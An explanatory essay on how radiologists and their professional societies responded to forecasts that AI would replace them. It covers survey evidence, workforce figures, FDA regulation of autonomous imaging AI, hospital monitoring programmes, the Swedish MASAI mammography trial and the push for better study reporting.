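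Others argued from history. *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2018 article, answered "No" to whether radiology schools should close, arguing that earlier inventions such as ultrasound and MRI had strengthened radiologists' role. The Radiological Society of North America titled its piece on the subject *Machine Learning is the Next Chapter of Radiology, Not the Last*. An essay from the same year by a leader of the American College of Radiology contains an early version of what became the standard line, that "those radiologists who leverage the power of AI may replace those who don't".

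The best-known version, which uses "will" instead of "may", comes at the end of *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, a 2019 editorial by the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz. The editorial supports it with several kinds of evidence of varying strength.

The most persuasive argument against replacement at the time was about rare diseases. Researchers usually tested AI on one condition or a handful, but a catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings. A program that matches specialists on common chest conditions may therefore be useless for an unusual one. This was a good argument in 2019, but it was based on the software then available and weakens as programs cover more conditions.

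Langlotz also recalled an earlier generation of AI, the computer-aided detection systems that American radiologists bought in large numbers after Congress provided extra payment for using them on mammograms. Later evidence indicated that these systems did not appreciably change radiologists' accuracy. This example is a fair warning about hype, but it also counts against augmentation, because the systems were assistants. It is hard to reconcile with Langlotz's other claim that people and machines together have done better than either alone.

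The editorial's argument about jobs relied on the example of bank tellers. The United States had 485,000 tellers in 1985, when cash machines were spreading, and 527,000 in 2002. Langlotz added a figure of 638,000 for 2018, but it was a projection from a 2011 article, so it could not show what had happened to tellers after 2011.

The slogan is compatible with heavy job losses. If AI let each radiologist read twice as many scans while the number of scans grew by half, hospitals would need only three-quarters as many radiologists. Everyone still employed would be using AI, so the slogan would have come true. Langlotz disclosed stock options in four companies and research contracts with three large manufacturers. The slogan also suits people who sell AI, because it encourages radiologists to adopt it, and this may help explain why it spread so widely.

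### How many radiologists and students were afraid

The largest early survey of radiologists' fears, *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021), ran from April to July 2019. It asked radiologists and trainees in 54 countries whether AI endangered the diagnostic radiologist's job. About 13% said yes and 25% said maybe, which the researchers combined into a 38% "fear of replacement". Most of that group did not expect replacement. When asked for their reasons, 82% predicted that the role would change, while 42 people, or 4% of the whole sample, expected AI to take it over completely.

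In a survey by Huisman and colleagues, fear of replacement was more common among respondents with basic knowledge of AI than among those with intermediate or advanced knowledge. They concluded that training might help adoption. But radiologists who like AI are more likely to study it, so the survey cannot show that training would reduce fear.

*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini et al., 2019) surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology in late 2018. Of the 675 who finished, 218 expected AI to increase the number of jobs, 157 expected it to reduce it, and 300 expected no effect. *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* found that 30% of 3,666 radiology trainees in China thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists, and 78% thought radiologists should embrace it.

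The two European-led surveys had very low response rates. Codari and colleagues got completed questionnaires from 2.8% of the people they contacted, and Huisman and colleagues got replies from under 3% of the Italian and French societies' members. People with strong feelings about AI, whether positive or negative, were probably more likely to answer. The surveys show that a sizeable minority was worried, but they don't reliably measure how large it was.

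Medical students had more reason to worry than established radiologists, since they could still choose something else. Their answers differ widely from one survey to another:

- In a Swiss survey that *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* describes, 26% of the students who did not plan to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons.
- A survey in the review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* found that AI deterred 17% of students from radiology.
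- In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, about 80% of 281 students rejected the idea that AI could replace radiologists.
- In *Knowledge and Perceptions of AI Among Medical Students in Morocco*, 63% picked radiology as the specialty AI would affect most, and 56% said they were not inclined to choose specialties that AI heavily influences.

It is harder to show that the forecasts changed what students did. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links them to a fall in radiology's popularity in France, from first place among specialties in 2012 to seventh in 2017. Most of that period came before the autumn of 2016, so the forecasts can explain at most part of the drop. AbuAttallah, Qrareya and colleagues (2026) surveyed 427 Palestinian students and interns in *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*.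 Those without radiology teaching in their early years, or without experience of radiology research, were much less likely to consider the specialty. Departments short of applicants might gain more from improving their teaching than from publishing more reassurance.

Discussion of AI is less guarded on online forums. Weber, Wyszynski and colleagues (2024), in *How do medical professionals make sense (or not) of AI?*, analysed 181 threads posted in medical sections of Reddit between 2015 and 2022. Of the 1,153 labels they gave to passages about the consequences of AI, 981 concerned what would happen to the medical professions and 101 concerned medical practice. The professions category covers any change in doctors' roles, not only job loss, but Weber and colleagues found that fear of replacement played a major part in the arguments.

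*Hierarchy and hope* (Pushani, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,403 Reddit comments from December 2022 to August 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. It sorts the discussion into two main themes, AI as an enhancement and AI as a replacement. In the titles of four threads, medical students asked whether radiology would survive or why people doubted it. Those threads held more than a quarter of the student comments (224 of 832). Commenters expected AI to replace non-medical workers first, then nurse practitioners and physician assistants, then primary care doctors and diagnostic specialists, and surgeons last. The forums were for doctors and future doctors, so commenters mostly expected AI to replace other people before them. Nobody can verify who wrote the comments, and because the study searched for threads about AI, it can't show how often doctors think about the subject.

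### Radiologist numbers since 2016

Employment in radiology grew, contrary to what Hinton's advice implied. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, a rise of 55%. By then it was also using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. US training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Gans quotes these figures from an essay by Deena Mousa, which also reports that vacancy rates were at a record high and that average pay had reached $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015.

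The American College of Radiology projects that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years (Stempniak, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). That is less than 1% a year, and projected supply is poor evidence of how many radiologists hospitals will need, though news coverage often cites the figure as a rebuttal of Hinton. Mayo's growth is firmer evidence because it has already happened, but Mayo is a rich, expanding institution and therefore not typical.

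Hinton began revising his view long before these figures came out. *Is the Singularity Near?* dates the change to the months after the talk, when he learned how much radiologists do besides interpreting images. In May 2025 he told Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* by e-mail that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He added that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to extracts in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

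In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton described errors behind his 2016 forecast. One was economic. Doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper, so making radiologists faster does not mean fewer are needed. Another was that he had based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a radiology job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

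Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's time. But a 2025 paper by Langlotz, averaging two observational studies, found that performing and interpreting scans took up 67%, and talking to patients 0.2%. The studies covered few people, mainly in academic hospitals, and the 67% includes carrying out procedures. Even so, the figures seem to weaken the common reply that radiologists do far more than read scans. Hinton may have been less wrong about what radiologists do than about the amount of work, which he assumed would stay the same.

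### What AI can read now, and what that means for jobs

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, arguing that other workers can feel safer because the workers most obviously at risk are thriving. This argument holds only if radiologists have already faced AI that could replace them. But most radiology models that Mousa described in 2025 looked for one finding in one type of image, insurers were reluctant to cover fully automated diagnosis, and a retrained model needed fresh approval. Radiologists therefore prospered up to 2025 while AI assisted them, which is little evidence of what would happen if AI read most scans alone.

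AI's abilities have moved closer to that point. Knowable Magazine reports that by 2026 AI could match or exceed radiologists in interpreting some kinds of images. Studies that Langlotz reviews suggest that AI can identify up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, as almost certainly normal and not needing a human reader. When people read only the rest, overall accuracy is at least as good as when they read everything.

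Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, used such findings to estimate how much of radiologists' working time AI could save within five years. He listed 15 uses of AI, estimated how each would affect each task, and multiplied the effects together. For mammograms, for example, he assumed that AI would remove half of the reading and that automatically drafted reports would save 20% of the time on the remainder. Those two changes alone would leave 40% of the original reading time (0.5 × 0.8). Across all tasks, he projected a 33% cut in hours, with a range of 14% to 49%. He used his own judgement where he found no published evidence, so the range is not a statistical margin of error.

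Langlotz concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in scanning will more than make up for the time saved on each scan. His central estimate of 33% fewer hours per scan does not quite support this, because the number of scans would have to rise by 49% (1 ÷ 0.67) to keep radiologists equally busy. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, and doubling in ten years means growth of about 41% in five. At that rate, the total hours needed would fall by about 5%. His conclusion may still be right, because existing shortages could absorb a fall of that size and he expects hospitals to adopt AI more slowly than the model assumes. At the top of his range, though, the number of scans would have to almost double in five years to keep radiologists equally busy.

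The case for keeping a radiologist involved depends on people and AI making different mistakes. Langlotz described to *Knowable Magazine* a hypothetical AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both would overlook only 0.5% of nodules (5% of 10%). To get that benefit, the radiologist must accept the AI's correct findings and still notice what it missed. People don't do this reliably. In one study the magazine cites, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them wrong answers. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An AI that outperforms radiologists on its own could in principle also outperform a radiologist working with it, and only testing on each kind of scan can show which is better.

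Hinton now thinks that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He said he was not sure whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

### What the fear produced

The clearest case of the forecast changing practice is at the Mayo Clinic. Stempniak writes that its radiology chair, Matthew Callstrom, and colleagues were "spurred by Hinton's prediction" to form a team that assessed AI tools, with the aim that AI should "make us better". This account of motive is unusually direct, but it surfaced nine years later, and a hospital with Mayo's resources would probably have adopted AI anyway.

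The American College of Radiology founded its Data Science Institute in 2017. In an essay, the college's leader presented the institute as a response to talk of AI replacing radiologists, but the tasks listed there mostly concern safety and quality: choosing clinical problems worth solving, setting methods for building training and test data, and monitoring algorithms in use. The leader also complained that some radiologists were discouraging medical students from joining the specialty, which gave the college a reason to look confident about radiology's future.

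By the four checks, there is moderate evidence that fear led to the institute's creation. The dates fit, since the institute was set up within about a year of the main forecasts. The wording is weak evidence, because the mission statement quoted in the essay mentions improved medical care but not jobs. Radiologists certainly set up the institute, but that doesn't show why they did. The need to test the deep-learning products that companies were developing for radiology is a good alternative explanation. Fear probably made the college act sooner and more publicly than it otherwise would have.

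Wording is much better evidence that the slogan spread. At a 2021 forum of radiology societies, the Chinese Society of Radiology's representative quoted it and credited Langlotz by name, according to *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*. Langlotz was still repeating it in 2026. But the slogan is not binding, and the practice it encourages, learning to use AI well, has spread unevenly. In the survey by Codari and colleagues, 69% of respondents wanted teaching on AI's advantages and limits, and only six of 675 wanted to learn how to avoid it. The college's trainees started an online AI journal club that attracted hundreds. Yet *Knowable Magazine* reports that in a 2026 American Medical Association survey of American physicians, not just radiologists, more than a quarter of respondents had received no AI training and only 11% had received a lot.

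The debate about jobs also led radiologists to talk about safety. *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*, a 2019 white paper from the European Society of Radiology, asks whether AI will replace radiologists and answers "NO". It says the most likely danger is instead that people will follow computers' instructions out of awe. It recommends that radiologists educate themselves and help researchers deploy AI safely. The mammography study suggests that this danger is real, although shifting attention from jobs to safety also suits a threatened profession.

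In *Is AI Coming for My Future Job*, the American College of Radiology reassures medical students that it will be a long time before anyone but a radiologist gives the final sign-off on a report. The timing depends as much on regulators, insurers and courts as on the software, and the college itself lobbies over the rules.

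## Radiology societies on AI that reads images without a radiologist

Radiologists had settled on the position that AI would assist them, but they still had to decide whether it should ever read a scan alone. In mid-2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA that AI should not yet read scans without a radiologist. The College has since built a system for testing and monitoring AI in the hospitals that use it. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, Swedish researchers found that AI could replace the second radiologist on most mammograms. In September 2026 a Berlin company obtained European certification for software that reports some mammograms without a radiologist.

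### What radiologists learned from mammography software

The computer-aided detection (CAD) software that Langlotz recalled marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. Extra payment for its use helped it spread, and that payment was partly a response to worries in the 1990s about how unevenly American radiologists read mammograms. In a 2015 study of digital mammograms read with and without CAD, the software made no appreciable difference to radiologists' accuracy.

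False alarms may explain the failure. Suppose five of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the software wrongly marks one normal mammogram in ten. For every 1,000 women, it would raise about 100 false alarms and correctly mark at most five cancers. A radiologist who has dismissed dozens of marks in a row may also dismiss a mark on a real cancer.

Langlotz told this story in 2019 as a "cautionary tale" for newer AI tools, which had been cleared on results from a few health organisations. The payment is also part of the lesson, because practices received it for using CAD whether or not they found more cancers, and so had little financial reason to check whether CAD helped.

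### The 2020 letter to the FDA

The FDA authorised an autonomous eye test in 2018. In February 2020 it held a workshop where researchers and developers suggested ways to authorise autonomous AI in radiology. Howard Fleishon, who chaired the College, and Bruce Haffty, who chaired RSNA, replied in a joint letter. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they were concerned with programs that would identify normal scans or rule out critical diseases.

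Fleishon and Haffty's main argument was that hospitals use different scanners and settings and treat different patients. They pointed to published research in which algorithms often did poorly across varied populations. A program can read images well where its developers trained it and badly at another hospital, and if no radiologist there looks at the images, nobody may notice. They added that there was no established way to make sure a program kept performing well over the years. They worried most about programs that keep learning after release, and doubted that the FDA could ensure the safety of such programs without an expert physician overseeing each use, as Oakes (2020) reported in *Radiologists to FDA*.

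They also argued that radiologists can notice problems other than the one they are checking for. A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for a collapsed lung may well notice a tumour, which a program will not report if it wasn't trained to find tumours. This objection applies even if the program never makes a mistake at its own task.

The survey evidence in the letter was weaker. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, the College had found that only 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice. Of those users, 93% called its results inconsistent, and 95% said they would not use it unless a physician also read the image. These products were designed to assist, so their faults are weak evidence about a product built and tested to work alone. The 95% figure also reflects radiologists' own opinion about whether radiologists are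 needed.

Fleishon and Haffty asked for several things:

- Developers should test algorithms on images from many sites, with varied patients and equipment.
- Labels should state which equipment and imaging protocols a product works with.
- The FDA should check that products keep working as expected after they go on sale.
- The FDA should wait to create a route for autonomous AI until supervised products were in wider use and had a documented safety record.

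A sensible reason to wait is that supervised use produces evidence, since the hospital can compare answers each time a radiologist and a program read the same scan. But unless somebody sets an acceptable error rate in advance, a request to wait can be renewed indefinitely.

The societies were open to some autonomous AI. They encouraged the FDA to start with programs that look for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans done for other reasons and send the result straight to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these conditions already, but the finding tends to go unnoticed in the report.

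This kind of autonomous AI takes no reading away from radiologists, and it is also less dangerous. If a program overlooks osteoporosis in someone who came in with a broken wrist, the patient is no worse off than if the program had not been used, whereas a radiologist may never see a mammogram that a program wrongly declares normal. The line the societies drew is therefore equally consistent with protecting radiologists' work and with protecting patients.

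The FDA could meet most of the letter's requests without changing its practice. The radiology algorithms on the market in 2020 already required human oversight, so the letter can't have created that requirement. The next challenge came from people who wanted less review of AI in general. Early in 2021, the outgoing US health secretary proposed permanently exempting several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The College, RSNA and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine urged the new administration to reject this "midnight" proposal, according to the American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021). The exemption did not take effect, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025.

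### How a hospital tests and monitors a tool

After asking the FDA to monitor AI products once they are on sale, the societies began to do some of this themselves. In January 2024, RSNA, the College and three other radiology societies issued a joint statement on developing and using AI tools (Imaging Technology News, 2024). According to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), the societies recommended that hospitals monitor tools, preferably continuously, re-evaluate each one at least once a year, and set up a group with the authority to deal with problems.

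The College turned similar ideas into two programmes. ARCH-AI, which opened in mid-2024, recognises hospitals and imaging centres that follow its criteria for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. Assess-AI, a registry introduced at the end of that year, collects data on how AI tools perform in use.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), whose three authors hold posts at the College, describes the steps a hospital takes to adopt AI software. The software might look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans, one of the uses that Assess-AI covers. A committee of radiologists, computing staff and compliance officers first writes down what the software is for and reviews the maker's test results. The hospital adds the product to an inventory, with its version number and the name of the person responsible for it, and the security team checks it.

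The hospital then does local acceptance testing. It first sets a minimum score, then runs the software on a representative sample of its own scans and has experts settle the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree. The software goes into use only if it reaches the minimum score.

Local testing matters even for software that works as its maker claims. Suppose the brain-bleed program catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. If 30% of the scans in the maker's study showed a bleed, about 89% of the program's alerts would have been correct. In a hospital where only 5% of scans show one, about 49% of its alerts would be correct. Doctors who expected 89% might conclude that the software was broken, or start ignoring it, as radiologists may have done with CAD.

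After the program goes live, the hospital sends Assess-AI the program's results, the radiologists' reports and details of each scan, with patients' identities removed. A large language model extracts the radiologist's conclusion from each report, and the registry calculates how often the program agreed. The hospital can compare its agreement rate with those of other sites using AI for the same purpose. If agreement drops after a scanner upgrade, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version, open the disputed cases, and ask the maker for a fix. Monitoring is meant to catch such declines, whether gradual or sudden, which are known as drift. In its guidance, the College also tells sites to define "stop rules" for when to switch a program off.

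A weakness of this method is that it treats the radiologist's report as the right answer. If radiologists start to defer to the software, agreement will rise even as both miss the same bleeds. The method also cannot work in this form for autonomous AI, because there is no radiologist's report to compare with the software's answer. The College's registry can help show whether a program is ready to work alone, but monitoring the program afterwards would take a different method, such as having radiologists read a random sample of scans.

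### How many sites do this

Dana Smetherman, the College's chief executive, said that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI and that more than 50 other systems were in the process of joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI, with dozens more signing contracts or setting up. The numbers can differ because ARCH-AI requires a site to register for Assess-AI but not to be sending it data yet. Sites also attest to their own compliance, according to the College's *Site Attestation Information*, so the 965 facilities are those whose owners say they have the right procedures.

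Other evidence suggests that monitoring is patchy. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in spring 2024. Most of their AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use, and they usually monitored the tools by comparing AI results with radiologists' reports by hand, after the fact. They complained most about lacking staff time and money, and about not knowing how to build a process to cover many different tools. The interviewees had a known interest in AI, so an ordinary department may well do less. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

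In May 2026 the College's governing council approved a "practice parameter" for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists much the same duties as ARCH-AI, including an inventory, local acceptance testing and monitoring for drift. On 1 December the College announced an accreditation programme based on the parameter. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. It will cover products that the FDA regulates and some AI that it does not. The College presents accreditation as an independent way for a facility to demonstrate good practice, unlike self-attestation. Radiology Business reported in *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*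 that the College planned to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation existed.

### A trial with one reader instead of two

While American societies worked on monitoring, researchers in Sweden tested how much of the work of reading mammograms AI could take over. Screening programmes across Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to two groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. For 52,872 women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other 53,043, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

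*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and that early analysis showed 29% more cancers detected. The medical reference service epocrates gives the specificity as 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group found the extra cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that AI is safe, since some may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A rise would have suggested that the second radiologist had been catching dangerous cancers that one radiologist and AI missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading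 for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, though some news reports described it as a 12% reduction. The results did show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, which is what the researchers had set out to show.

So most mammograms do not seem to need two human readers, at least in a programme like Sweden's with this software. The trial provides much less evidence on whether they need even one, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It is also less relevant to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram already. Dropping the second reader from every mammogram would cut reading by 50%, and the Swedish programme achieved most of that reduction. To cut reading much further, a screening programme would have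 to let AI report some mammograms alone.

The Berlin company Vara now has permission to sell software in the European Union that reports some screening mammograms without a radiologist. The software reports those it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads the rest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms turn out to be normal, The Next Web reported in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, so the software could spare radiologists a large share of their reading, depending on how many mammograms it classifies as clearly normal.

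Vara's system for monitoring this product sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment and in daily performance. This partly answers the societies' complaint in 2020 that nobody could ensure performance over time. But a cancer in a mammogram reported as normal may not be found for two years. Until then, a site has to rely on indirect signs that something is wrong, or pay radiologists to recheck a sample.

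In a July 2025 editorial in RSNA's journal *Radiology*, the physician Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argued for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). If radiologists read worse when AI misleads them, as the mammography study in the previous section found, adding a radiologist to every case may sometimes reduce accuracy as well as take more time.

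### The attempt to skip FDA review

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review: programs that detect abnormalities, diagnose them, do both, or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A company that already had a relevant clearance could then sell new products of these types without asking the agency first, if it monitored them afterwards and trained their users. None of these products would have read scans alone, and Harrison.ai presented licensed radiologists as a safeguard, claiming that they would readily notice changes that made a product less safe.

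RSNA (2026) opposed the petition outright. It warned that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, and that good results on mammograms do not guarantee good results on lung scans. It also said that many practices had found AI models did not perform as expected on their own patients.

The American College of Radiology (2026) was less direct. Its comments passed on members' objections and then listed ten changes for the FDA to make if it granted the exemption. One change would have required manufacturers to sell exempt products only to sites that had contracted to take part in an independent national registry, and the College gave Assess-AI as an example of one.

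The College also suggested that if only doctors qualified to read images unaided could use exempt products, the FDA might rely on tests of the software alone and drop the requirement to show that doctors read better with it. This suggestion fits badly with the history of mammography CAD, which failed to help radiologists, because a test of the software alone can't show whether it helps the person using it.

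The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency's most telling evidence was that, over several years, it had put every submission for one category of CAD product on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a CAD product on the market, so experience had not prevented these problems.

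The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice the software's errors. A radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether a suspicious mark on a mammogram is cancer, so an error may not be apparent before it affects the patient's care. This supports the societies' demand for testing before sale, but it also undercuts the idea, common in their own statements, that a radiologist's review makes AI safe.

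Since then the FDA has moved a little closer to allowing AI to do the first reading. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the agency had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, its software that analyses chest X-rays and drafts a preliminary report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a company faster and closer contact with reviewers but does not permit it to sell the product.

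AI that drafts radiology reports is still some way from reading images alone. A speaker in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-rays Debate* cited a study in which chest radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-written reports without changes. Radiologists edit for style as well as accuracy, so someone would have to find out how many of the edits to the other 36% mattered before letting the software send reports without a radiologist's review. The speaker also described a trial in which an AI assistant cut reading time by 15%, from about 189 seconds to 160. A radiologist who must check every draft saves only a little time, which gives companies and hospitals a reason to push for autonomy.

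### Safety and income

Radiologists earn fees for reading scans, and a scan that software reports alone may earn them nothing. One might suspect that this influences their societies. The College also opposes letting non-physicians interpret images. In May 2026 it backed a bill on the role of radiologist assistants, who are trained radiographers working under a radiologist, and stressed that these assistants do not interpret exams (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

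In its comments on the petition, the College openly complained that insurers pay nothing specifically for validating or monitoring AI, and that an exemption would shift this work from companies and regulators to radiology practices. It also noted that the American Medical Association, in its billing rules, expects a device to have FDA clearance where the law requires it, so exempt products might make it harder to create new billing codes. The College in effect answers the suspicion of self-interest by arguing that payment and safety are connected, because large hospitals may be able to afford to check software but small practices will have to rely on the maker's claims. This seems right, and the CAD episode supports it, since practices were then paid for using the software but not for finding out whether it worked.

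The shortage of radiologists weakens the income motive for now, though the motive would grow if AI left them short of work. Departments with unfilled posts and growing queues lose little when software takes over the easiest normal scans. In reporting their results, the MASAI researchers presented AI partly as a way to relieve overworked radiologists.

The College has since acquired another interest. It runs the registry, the recognition programme and now the accreditation scheme, so rules that require monitoring would bring it participants regardless of what happened to reading fees. That gives it a reason to favour AI that hospitals use widely and check constantly, which a body that simply wanted to keep AI out would be unlikely to do. If Vara's customers produce good evidence on mammograms that no radiologist reads, the societies' response will be a better guide to their motives than what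 they wrote when the evidence was thin.

### How much the societies influenced the rules

The societies may have influenced the FDA's April 2026 denial, but the evidence is inconclusive. Both sent comments in late February, and the College reported its members' view that one clearance does not prove a company's quality system sound for other products. Five weeks later, the FDA wrote that a clearance may not show that a company is proficient even in the methods behind the cleared device. The two texts make a similar argument but share no unusual phrase that would suggest borrowing. RSNA and the FDA also both recommended "predetermined change control plans", in which a company gets advance permission for specified updates, but the FDA had invented those plans itself.

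The FDA would probably have rejected the petition even without the societies' opposition, because it had its own record of faulty submissions, drawn from files that only the agency could see. The societies were also among many opponents, as most of the more than 45 comments opposed the exemption. The societies may have made the decision easier to defend, but there is little sign that they changed it.

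The societies' influence on hospital practice is much clearer because they wrote the standards themselves. The inventory, the local acceptance test and the duty to monitor appear in ARCH-AI, then in the practice parameter, and then in the accreditation plan. Tessa Cook, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee that wrote the parameter and now chairs the College commission on informatics. However, Chow and colleagues list similar recommendations from British standards bodies and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of American health systems and other organisations.

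These standards currently bind only the sites that choose to adopt them. Congress set a precedent for mandatory standards in 1992, when it required mammography facilities to be accredited. According to the American College of Radiology, several states are now considering measures on governance and accountability for AI in patient care. Any of these measures could require hospitals to do what the College now recommends.

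## Journal reporting rules and the demand for outside testing

The College's standards apply once a hospital has chosen an AI product. Another group, mostly doctors, statisticians and journal editors with experience of clinical trials, was more concerned with the research that persuades hospitals to choose one. They wanted AI treated like a new drug. Many drugs that look good in the laboratory fail in patients, so doctors expect a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. By mid-2019 researchers had published dozens of papers in which AI matched or beat doctors at reading images, but only two randomised trials of such AI.

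These clinicians produced a set of checklists for research papers, which researchers follow fairly well although few journals enforce them. Outside testing had more visible results. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers showed that a sepsis alarm used at hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at their own hospital. By 2025, the country's main hospital accreditor was advising hospitals to check how well AI tools work on their own patients.

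### Papers that compared AI with doctors

Xiaoxuan Liu, an ophthalmology researcher in Birmingham, and colleagues searched more than 31,000 records for studies that compared deep learning with health professionals at diagnosing disease from images. Their review, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (2019), included 82 studies. Only 25 had external validation, meaning that they tested the model on patients from a different place or period than its training data. Testing only at the original hospital would not reveal the problem that the radiology societies raised with the FDA, which was that software can read images badly elsewhere.

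Only 14 of those 25 studies tested the software and the professionals on the same sample. In those 14, the software detected 87.0% of disease cases and the professionals 86.4%. The software correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy cases and the professionals 90.5%. Liu's team concluded that the two performed equally well, but the comparison covered only about a sixth of all the studies reviewed, and the team had used the most accurate result from each.

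*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 similar studies and compared the strength of their research with that of their claims.

| What the researchers did or wrote | Studies out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Collected cases prospectively, as patients arrived | 9 |
| Tested the AI prospectively in a working clinic | 6 |
| Made their data public | 4 |
| Ran a study at high overall risk of bias | 58 |
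| Described AI in the abstract as at least as good as clinicians | 61 |
| Added in the abstract that prospective trials were needed | 9 |

Researchers called the AI superior to clinicians in 23 of the abstracts, none of which mentioned a need for prospective trials. The comparison group usually had only four experts. Researchers suggested in seven papers that doctors could start using the algorithm, but they had tested it prospectively in a real clinic in only two.

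Research on existing scans is cheap and is a sensible first step. It was also the norm in radiology. The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* found that 98% of 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 were retrospective and only 77 included external validation. Nagendran and colleagues objected mainly to the conclusions people drew from such work. They quoted headlines about AI beating doctors at diagnosing skin cancer and warned that public and commercial demand for AI could grow faster than the evidence. Their stated aims included avoiding hype and protecting patients.

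One of the two completed trials they found illustrates the danger. Software for diagnosing childhood cataracts had been right 98% of the time in an earlier, non-randomised test. In a randomised trial with 350 children at Chinese eye clinics, it was right 87% of the time, against 99% for senior consultants. Its advice on whether to operate was right 71% of the time, against 97% for the consultants. The software was much faster, which may be why patients were slightly more satisfied with it. The other trial, of software that points out polyps during colonoscopy, favoured AI, so the demand for trials did not always work against the technology.

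### What the reporting guidelines require

A reader can judge a trial only if the researchers describe it properly. Since 1996, medical journals have used CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial must contain. The standard list included items such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms occurred, but it had none for problems specific to software, such as an update halfway through the trial.

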